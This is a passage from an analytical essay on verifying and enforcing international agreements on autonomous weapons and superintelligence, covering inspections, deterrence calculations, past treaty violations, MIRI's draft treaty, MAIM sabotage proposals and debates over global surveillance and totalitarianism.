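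The scheme also covers only weapons that the army has registered. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the price of the weapons, which is plausible for a large military aircraft but less so for a disposable quadcopter. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones. Inspectors could hardly visit them all, and most would be destroyed before anyone could collect their codes.

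Jamming is another difficulty because it can cut a drone's radio link just before impact, and the device on board may then never receive the code from the control station. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests sending the data back to the station before the attack and storing both codes there. That could show that a person had chosen a target before the link failed, but not that the drone then attacked that target.

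A recording can also show that a person gave the order without showing that they had good reason to. Wan and colleagues describe an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. They cite a *Military Times* investigation that found the likely cause was a targeting failure. An AI system had used old data that still listed the school as a military compound, and the people involved had deferred to it. A glass box could still have confirmed that humans were in control of the attack. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, but this would rule out much of the software that armies already use.

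The ICRC's proposed rules would need different records, because they allow some weapons to select their own targets. Inspectors would need to know what kinds of target the weapon was set to detect, where it could go, and how long it could operate. A sealed record of these settings at launch might be simpler than one of every attack, though it wouldn't show whether civilians were nearby when the weapon fired.

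Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, inspections and intelligence would together make cheating too risky to be worth its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits have looked much less hypothetical since the war in Ukraine began.

### Evidence from the wreckage

Investigators can sometimes gather evidence without the army's cooperation. Kallenborn proposes that they examine drones that have crashed or been shot down. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated by itself, while one without an AI chip probably couldn't have chosen its own target. A drone with an AI chip may or may not have chosen its own target, since software that only steers towards a target uses the same hardware.

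This worked after the Zaporizhzhia attack, but investigators will learn less from a drone that encrypts its code or destroys its own computer. Even so, this approach has a large advantage over glass boxes because it also works on weapons from countries that never joined the treaty.

Without physical evidence or reliable records, an accusation can remain unresolved for years. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, though he acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of doing so. Three years later, Altmann could still write only that autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

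### Secrets that inspectors might learn

Inspections of data centres could expose commercial secrets. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. They couldn't take any data away, and the site would keep a log of what they looked at, but they could still remember useful ideas. The draft limits this problem somewhat by allowing only training methods from an approved list, so the code shouldn't contain many new ones.

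Military data centres are harder to inspect. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that verification rarely gives full transparency, because states don't want to reveal everything their armed forces can do. MIRI's draft would let sensitive sites have fewer visits from foreigners and more automatic checks. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find this unfair. It could also leave a dangerous gap, since a military data centre can train a superintelligence as well as a civilian one can. Barnett suggests that satellite pictures, power supplies and purchase records could partly replace visits, but these are better at showing that a data centre exists than at showing what it is doing.

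A device that automatically monitors a network for inspectors could also spy for their government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends examining these devices thoroughly, restricting what they can record and using them only for large-scale computing. If a device can also switch chips off, several parties should have to agree before anyone uses it.

Nuclear inspectors have managed similar conflicts. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks under the START treaty of 1991 despite decades of distrust. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Baker also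 recommends setting up an incomplete inspection system early, so that governments could quickly fill the gaps once they had the political will. This supports the view that verification is possible, but it doesn't mean anyone could rely on it soon.

With autonomous weapons, the army that carried out an attack would keep the recordings and decide what to release. It might refuse to release them even if a person had ordered the attack, because they could reveal its tactics or the range of its cameras, or show that the attack was unlawful for some other reason. Inspectors therefore couldn't conclude from a refusal that the attack was autonomous.

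## What could be done when a state broke the rules?

The risk of being caught deters a state from breaking an agreement only if the state expects a penalty. At its simplest, deterrence requires that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceed the gain from cheating.

Suppose a government thinks a secret violation would be worth $10 billion to it, and that the other members would respond with sanctions costing it $30 billion if they found out. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching the violation, the government expects to lose $15 billion, more than it would gain, so it has a reason to obey. At 25 percent it expects to lose $7.5 billion and will cheat. The expected loss is also $7.5 billion if the chance of being caught is 50 percent but the government thinks the others are only 50 percent likely to impose the sanctions. If it is sure nobody will punish it, even perfect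 inspectors won't deter it.

The condition also fails when the gain is decisive military superiority. Suppose the government values that at $1 trillion. Even if it were certain to be caught and sanctioned, it would lose only $30 billion, and with overwhelming superiority it could probably force the other countries to lift the sanctions. The others would therefore have to stop the project before it succeeded. If p is the chance that they do, the government gains $1 trillion with probability 1 − p and loses $30 billion with probability p, so it is deterred only if p is above 1,000/1,030, or about 97 percent. For the $10 billion violation, the same calculation gives 25 percent. Threatening a war that would cost the government $1 trillion would lower the 97 percent to 50, which helps to explain why plans for controlling superintelligence so often include force as the last step.

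These threats are meant for leaders who think they could control a superintelligence. A state usually has much less to gain from breaking rules on autonomous weapons. Sanctions might be enough to deter it in peacetime, but they are unlikely to deter an army that is losing a war.

### Treaties that states broke or left

The worst known violation of an arms treaty is probably the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, as Thierer notes, immediately began to develop such weapons in secret on a massive scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The treaty has no inspectors, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme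 in 1992, but nobody punished Moscow for it.

Thierer also lists Iraq among the states that ignored the biological treaty. Iraq signed it but didn't ratify it until 1991, so its nuclear programme is the clearer breach. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared while it worked on a bomb elsewhere, sometimes in neighbouring buildings. The inspectors had no practical way to check those places. The world found out about the bomb programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

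North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and by 1992 IAEA inspectors had taken samples indicating that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By 2022 the Security Council had passed nine major sanctions resolutions against it, but North Korea still has its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

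Iran, which critics often put in the same group, has a more complicated record. An exile group exposed its secret enrichment plant in 2002, and several rounds of UN sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in exchange for relief from most of the sanctions. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to those limits when the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, far beyond what power stations need. Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. A threat works only if the threatened state believes that obeying will spare it the penalty, and Iran had reason to doubt this after 2018.

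The five countries that recently left the landmine treaty followed its rules for withdrawal. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave the required six months' notice in 2025, and their withdrawals had all taken effect by February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't provide for. None of the six was penalised. These governments had kept the treaty for years while they felt fairly safe. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines more valuable to them, and they faced no penalty that would offset that.

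### What the treaties can take credit for

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea is the only country that joined it as a non-nuclear state and went on to test a bomb. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then checked its account of the program.

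The NPT isn't the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their bomb projects. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Bombs are also expensive, and most governments may never have wanted one. The treaty probably made it easier to go without them, because it gave governments a way to see that their neighbours weren't building bombs, but nobody knows how many nuclear states there would be without it.

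The chemical weapons treaty has a more tangible result. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of all of them. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. But some of the destruction would have happened anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, much of which was old and dangerous to store, and gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. The inspectors' main contribution was to verify the destruction, so members did not have to rely on each other's claims.

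Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could only confirm the destruction of weapons that states declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under an American threat of air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons but kept some back. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in response. A joint UN and OPCW team concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. After another chemical attack in 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck other Syrian sites. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation in 2021.

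### Whether inspectors made the difference

| Treaty | Regular inspections? | A serious breach | How others found out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Iraq, before 1991 | Inspections after a lost war | Sanctions and forced disarmament |
| Nuclear | Yes | North Korea, by 1992 | Inspectors' samples | Mostly sanctions, after 2006 |
| Chemical | Yes | Syria, after 2013 | Investigations of attacks | Air strikes, loss of vote |
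| Biological | No | Soviet Union, after 1972 | A defector | None |
| Landmines | No | Ukraine, 2025 | Its own announcement | None |

Inspected treaties don't look obviously better kept than the others, but the comparison is biased against them. Governments insist on inspectors where cheating is most tempting, so those treaties should attract more cheats. Where there are no inspectors, outsiders learn only of the violations that an accident or a defector reveals. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, which may be why its list of known violators is short.

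In 2023, IAEA inspectors went to a site in Libya and found that drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium were gone. Thierer counts the loss as a failure, but the world knew about it because of the inspection. No international inspector would notice if a country's stock of anthrax disappeared.

Iraq is a better test because the same government faced both weak and strong inspections. It cheated under the weak ones. After 1991, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere, and they destroyed most of Iraq's forbidden weapons despite years of obstruction. American teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no usable stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Strong inspections therefore seem to have worked, but Iraq accepted them only because it had lost a war, and it was also under heavy sanctions. The invasion is also a warning, because the American and British governments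 went to war partly over weapons that no longer existed.

Inspectors clearly help others learn of a breach sooner, but they have much less effect on what happens next, which has depended on how strong the violator was and who protected it.

### MIRI's ladder from questions to force

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out what members would do about a suspected violation:

1. **Questions.** A member raises its concern. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
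2. **Inspection.** The Executive Council can order a visit to a suspected site, and the country has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. **Penalties.** If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Members can also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. **Force.** Members may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

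The draft calls the last step "Protective Actions". A member may use force only if it has credible evidence that someone is building a superintelligence or is about to, and it must use no more than necessary. It has to say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or change the government. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate. Countries that never signed face the same threat.

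The second step, inspecting a suspected site, needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. The fourth step, using force, needs no prior approval. Any member may attack if it thinks the evidence is good enough, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. The draft avoids the deadlock of the Security Council by letting each government judge the evidence for itself, as the United States and Britain did before invading Iraq in 2003.

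Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a country from protecting itself, so it is better to write down when force is acceptable. They also think an open threat deters better than an implied one. Their legal argument is weaker, because it relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that this covers bombing a laboratory that has not been used in an attack.

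Sanctions, like jurisdictional certification, would hurt small countries that import their chips much more than the United States or China. Thierer accepts export controls on clearly hostile states, but he warns that broad controls can drive researchers and companies elsewhere, and that new sellers appear.

A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. It would have to use that year to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it would remain a possible target afterwards. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal. But a government that has decided to race has little reason to spend a year disarming first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that could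 permanently disable the chips, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences.

### The time others would have to react

All these steps have to be completed within the breakout time, which is how long a cheater would need to build what the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 deal with Iran lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The deal removed about two thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium.

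MIRI's draft takes no comparable step with AI, because it leaves the chips in place. A country with a million H100 chips running at half their 16-bit peak could perform 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs known in early 2026, in a little over two days. That is less than the five days allowed for an explanation. A superintelligence would presumably need more training than that, plus research that the treaty had prevented, so the real breakout time would be longer, but no one knows by how much. If it took 10^28 operations, the same chips would need about 230 days. If the number of chips doubled every year under the treaty, that would fall to 29 days after three years.

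*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses this problem for an imagined case in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. It finds that a voluntary agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that this time shrinks. If even a short lead would be decisive, two equally capable countries can't rely on the agreement at all.

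It envisions the other country restarting its own AI development. This requires no bombing, and a cheater who expects its rival to catch up has less to gain. The surviving chips shorten the cheater's breakout, but they also let its rival respond quickly. However, this response restarts the race. That is acceptable to a government that mainly fears falling behind, but for MIRI it is the catastrophe the treaty was supposed to prevent.

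An army could break out of a ban on autonomous weapons as fast as it could update its drones' software, before anyone could intervene. But the head start would rarely be decisive, because its enemies could update their drones too.

### Deterrence without an authority

Some strategists think states could stop a race to superintelligence without a regulator, by threatening each other. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the technology executive Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country seemed close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, and each country would hold back because it knew this.

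The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals strike before the project succeeds. They would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this is already feasible because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default, but that these are stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing.

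Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The forbidden step must be unavoidable on the way to the goal, and others must be able to monitor it and describe it clearly. The deterrer must be able and willing to carry out the threat, which must outweigh the gain from taking the step. The other side must also care about what it stands to lose and gain.

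The essay finds the choice of forbidden step especially weak. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. But companies hand over such work bit by bit, so there may never be a clear moment when a rival can say they have crossed the line. That point would also be very late to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also say that vague lines can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison has some force, but a blackout happens at a definite moment and everyone can see it, while an automated laboratory looks much like any other from outside.

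Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the virus that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. The essay reports that in war games the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them. By the earlier calculation, a prize worth $1 trillion requires about a 97 percent chance of stopping the cheater, and sabotage doesn't come close to that in any of these examples.

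Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a country has little reason to obey the threat. It would lose its project either by giving it up or through sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja make a more modest claim in reply, that the threat is useful even if it doesn't deter a determined country. That country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and refusing to negotiate or allow inspections would reveal its intentions.

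They also see MAIM as a route to a treaty, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspections instead. *Refining MAIM* at first finds this circular, because the rivals need inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is meant to secure those inspections. It would set the limits much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can watch. That would make MAIM much more like MIRI's treaty. The main remaining difference would be that a treaty gives countries an agreed way to complain before they attack.

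### When enforcement starts a war

In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Governments have bombed suspected weapons programmes before, in Iraq in 1981 and 1998, in Syria in 2007 and in Iran in 2025. But none of those countries had nuclear weapons, and nobody has bombed North Korea's programme since its first nuclear test. These precedents suggest that force is a believable threat against a small country that starts a secret project, but much less believable between the United States and China. If either did bomb the other's data centres, the promise in MIRI's draft not to retaliate would offer very little protection.

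The danger could grow as countries learn to defend themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which it considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack, but they say the race itself creates this risk, with or without their proposal. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war to waiting for a rival's superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway, but a treaty that authorises attacks could still make them more likely by making them look respectable. Thierer thinks pre-emptive military action can be as risky as doing nothing.

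The Security Council was supposed to make such decisions collectively, but the veto protects its permanent members. Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States or China would do the same if the Council tried to punish it over AI. The Iran nuclear deal contained a way round the veto for sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this process to restore the sanctions in 2025. Russia and China said they wouldn't recognise the restored sanctions, so the process couldn't ensure that every country enforced them.

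States could also make cheating less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the United States more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough matters less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If protected computer networks and secure nuclear forces cut the value of a breakout from $1 trillion to $100 billion, and the penalty stayed at $30 billion, the required chance of stopping it would fall from 97 to 77 percent. Resilience costs less than a war, and a state can build it without anyone's permission. But it offers much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls than against a rival who controls one.

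## Could the authority be more dangerous than what it regulates?

Inspectors who could find every secret AI project, backed by penalties no state could resist, would also be very useful to a tyrant. Advocates of strong global control rarely deny this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has made the most careful case for such control, lists its dangers himself.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. An atomic bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He expects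 that if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, some people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

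1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
2. **Limited global governance.** Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

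He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The remedy depends on who could cause the devastation. States would have to watch everybody if any individual could cause it, but watching citizens would achieve little if only powerful states could and they had strong incentives to do so. Surveillance might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. The world would instead need a way to hold states to an agreement. Bostrom names swarms of killer drones and artificial intelligence as possible dangers of this kind. In a note, he describes a race to superintelligence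 in which the leading developer has to launch its system before it is safe or lose to a more reckless competitor.

For superintelligence, Bostrom's argument currently supports an agreement among a few governments and companies, not surveillance of the whole population.

For technologies that individuals could misuse, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. If the system cost $140 per person a year, the total would be a little over $1 trillion a year, which he puts at less than 1 percent of world GDP.

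He also warns that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual beliefs. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way. Governments could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but a later government could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks waiting is risky too, because the system would take many years to build and a new technology might leave only days to react. To reduce the danger of misuse, he suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must give permission before anyone can use it.

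Thierer writes that Bostrom considers mass surveillance worth the sacrifice to save humanity, but the 2019 paper is more cautious. Bostrom says only that the hypothesis adds a reason for surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true. He declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the others.

### Totalitarianism as a catastrophe of its own

Thierer objects that surveillance might fail to prevent the catastrophe and would still let governments control what people say and where they go. He quotes Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote, "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk." He also asks who would set up, pay for and run a surveillance system, and doubts that the UN or anyone else could persuade every national leader to accept it.

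Tabarrok reaches that conclusion in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) by treating a world state much as others treat a powerful AI. Whatever goal people give the state, it must stay in power to achieve it, so it has a reason to crush dissent. He expects at least 15 percent of the population to resist a state that watched everyone, and says that executing them could itself be a catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Bostrom would agree about the danger of totalitarianism.

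The number of executions is the weakest part of Tabarrok's argument, because a government that can see everything can frighten most of its opponents into silence without killing them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. Fifteen percent of today's population would be about twelve times as many. A worldwide tyranny would probably do more harm through how it made people live, and for how long, than by killing them.

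The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage published on Econlib (2008), gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. His reasoning, from an earlier Econlib post (2005), is that a totalitarian regime survives its founders only if the next leaders still believe in it. As long as free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith. A world totalitarian government would not have this problem, because there would be no free countries to keep up with.

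This mechanism hardly applies to an agency that counts chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, every country would keep its own government and army, and people in one country could still see how people lived in another. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a would-be world tyrant would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench that dominance. It considers the whole sequence unlikely. A global authority would make the first step much easier if it had its own police and weapons, but not if it had only inspectors and cameras.

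Some of the loss of freedom would be deliberate. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. A researcher who thought the limits on AI were foolish could not escape them by moving either. The agreement would have to close off that escape because reckless developers could also use it to avoid good rules, and a single country with lax rules could undo the whole arrangement.

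Robin Hanson, another economist, had long feared that a world government might decay or forbid people to settle other planets. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he says he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. Better management alone therefore doesn't make an authority safe.

Hanson also questions how much of this power anyone needs. In his 2018 reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. If Hanson is right, the case for watching everybody is weak. But the case for watching large data centres doesn't depend on what small groups can do, and past weapons are a poor guide to superintelligent AI, which nobody has built.

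People can also worry too much about governments. A speaker in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says that people who think about these risks tend to notice what governments have done wrong and overlook the harm of having no government, as in Somalia. But Somalia is a poor comparison for a world without a global AI authority, because national governments would still exist.

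### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

The proposals differ enormously in how much surveillance they need.

| Proposal | What somebody would check | Whom this would affect |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC's weapons treaty | Nothing, since it has no inspectors | Nobody |
| Gubrud and Altmann's weapons treaty | Sealed records of attacks | Operators and commanders |
| Trager and colleagues' certification of countries | National regulators, large data centres and training runs | Officials and AI companies |
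| MIRI's draft treaty | Clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, training runs and research | Chip owners and AI researchers |
| Bostrom's Panopticon | Everything people do | Everyone |

Under MIRI's draft, chip inspectors would have no reason to enter ordinary people's homes, because ordinary people don't own 16 H100s. AI researchers are more exposed, because inspectors would interview them and governments would gather intelligence about their work. There are few such researchers (even 80,000 would be one person in 100,000 worldwide), but a government could easily use the same interviews and files against a scientist it disliked for other reasons.

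Scher and colleagues propose to limit such abuse by giving each authority a narrow task, putting several countries in control and making the work transparent. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that a country can stay free while its government has such powers, but they come from one country, where courts and elections protect against abuse. China, which would also apply the treaty, does not have either protection in the same form.

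As training takes less computation, enforcing limits on it comes closer to requiring that everyone be watched, not just data centres. Suppose a good home computer has a tenth of the power of an H100, so that MIRI's 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters equals 160 home computers. If better methods cut the necessary computation to a third each year, then after a little over four and a half years a single home computer could do what the largest unmonitored cluster can do today. If they cut it to a tenth each year, a home computer could do this after just over two years.

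Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. They propose restricting research partly to avoid this, since they would rather monitor some scientists now than everyone later. But if the restrictions failed, the authority would have to search people's homes or admit that it could no longer do its job. Officials who believed that human extinction was at stake would find it very hard to give up.

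Autonomous weapons don't create the same pressure. Hobbyists can already buy the parts to build them, but one homemade drone can't devastate civilization, so ordinary police work is a reasonable response even if it sometimes fails.

### Would the alternative leave power with ten people?

Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their treaty would encourage authoritarian rule. They say the present course is far worse. Whoever built a superintelligence that did what it was told might gain economic, military and technological power that nobody could match. A private company would probably build it, perhaps with government agencies, and with very little public oversight. Control might then rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". They say the treaty would prevent this and give people time to set up better institutions.

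The number is a guess about how companies make decisions, but the concern behind it is reasonable. The reply still assumes that someone will build a superintelligence and be able to control it. MIRI thinks such control is unlikely on the current path. If MIRI is right, the ten people would lose control of the machine too, and the world would face extinction instead of tyranny. The reply should therefore persuade optimists about alignment more than it persuades MIRI's supporters.

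It shows at most that the authority would be less dangerous than a race with no rules, not that it would be safe. Governments also have other choices. A government could require a company to share control of its most powerful system, or license its developers, without joining a worldwide halt. Someone who fears control by ten people in a boardroom might prefer those measures to a treaty that gives the decision to the American and Chinese governments.

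The treaty would also leave power with very few people. Two governments would decide whether the halt continued, and in each a handful of officials would probably have the last word. They would control a prohibition, though, and the power to forbid something is much smaller than the power a superintelligence could give them to dominate everyone. That difference would disappear once they ended the halt. Even if a globally monitored project then developed the technology, people would still have to decide who gave it orders.

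### Medicines and growth that never arrive

A halt would do some harm even if no official abused it. Scher and colleagues hope their limits on research would do negligible damage outside AI, but concede the limits might have to be fairly broad within it. Thierer expects a wider effect, because inspectors would have to examine all of a researcher's work to find the harmful part. Some researchers would avoid useful projects for fear of losing trade secrets or annoying the officials overseeing them.

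Tabarrok adds that restrictions can delay the inventions that would protect people. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, could reduce the danger from engineered diseases without anyone spying on laboratories. He therefore argues that faster progress on many fronts is safer. Suppose ten inventions will arrive in random order, and one is deadly while another is its antidote. If they arrive one at a time, the deadly one comes before the antidote half the time. If they arrive in two batches of five, that chance falls to about 28 percent, because there is a 4 in 9 chance that both are in the same batch.

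The calculation is right, but it assumes that every danger has an antidote people can use at once. With superintelligence, the antidote would be a reliable way to control it, which may take decades longer to develop than superintelligence itself. Bostrom would slow dangerous research and speed up protective research, but Tabarrok doubts that regulators can tell the two apart. Even when they can, he says, a ban may stop responsible developers but not dangerous ones. For example, a ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would stop General Electric and Hitachi from making cheaper reactor fuel, but North Korea would ignore it.

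A rough calculation suggests how large the benefits of the forbidden AI would have to be to outweigh its danger. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI would have prevented one death in a hundred, a 20-year halt would lead to 12 million more deaths. If the halt also halved a 10 percent chance of human extinction, it would save about 400 million lives on average, without counting future generations. The lives lost would equal the lives saved only if the AI could have prevented a third of all deaths over those 20 years. Some people expect advanced AI to cure most diseases and slow ageing. Bostrom notes that someone who cares a great deal about people alive today should count those who would die during a halt.

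The numbers change if the danger is smaller or the halt never ends. Bostrom calls a complete end to invention "permanent stagnation" and considers it an existential catastrophe in itself. MIRI's plan is much narrower. But officials would have a personal reason to prolong the halt, because they might be blamed for a disaster if they ended it too soon, and nobody could prove that they had ended it too late.

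### Companies that ask to be regulated

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Tabarrok calls preventing it "a serious challenge". An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because the leading companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. The regulator would have to hire from those companies, and its staff might hope to return to them.

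Critics are wary because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves ask for common standards, which new competitors might be unable to afford. But a company's motives don't determine whether it is right about the danger. Most people want medicines tested, even though the rules also benefit drug companies by keeping out small rivals.

A better way to judge the charge is by what each rule would do to the companies that support it. A licence that requires expensive tests would probably help them. A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would stop them from training their next frontier models, so it is much harder to explain as a trick to protect their profits.

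Even that ban could help them. MIRI's draft lets people keep using models that are already above the limit, but nobody could train a new one to compete with them. The companies that owned the best models when the treaty began could keep their lead for decades. Models that anyone can download would provide some competition, and governments could control prices or require the companies to share access. MIRI would presumably consider this a small drawback compared with the benefit of survival, but a company that was safely ahead might support the treaty precisely to protect its lead.

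### Countries without a vote

MIRI's council would start with the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's population. Everyone else would live under limits that their governments had no vote on, and states that refused to join could face sanctions or even force. Chinese citizens would have a government on the council but couldn't vote its leaders out.

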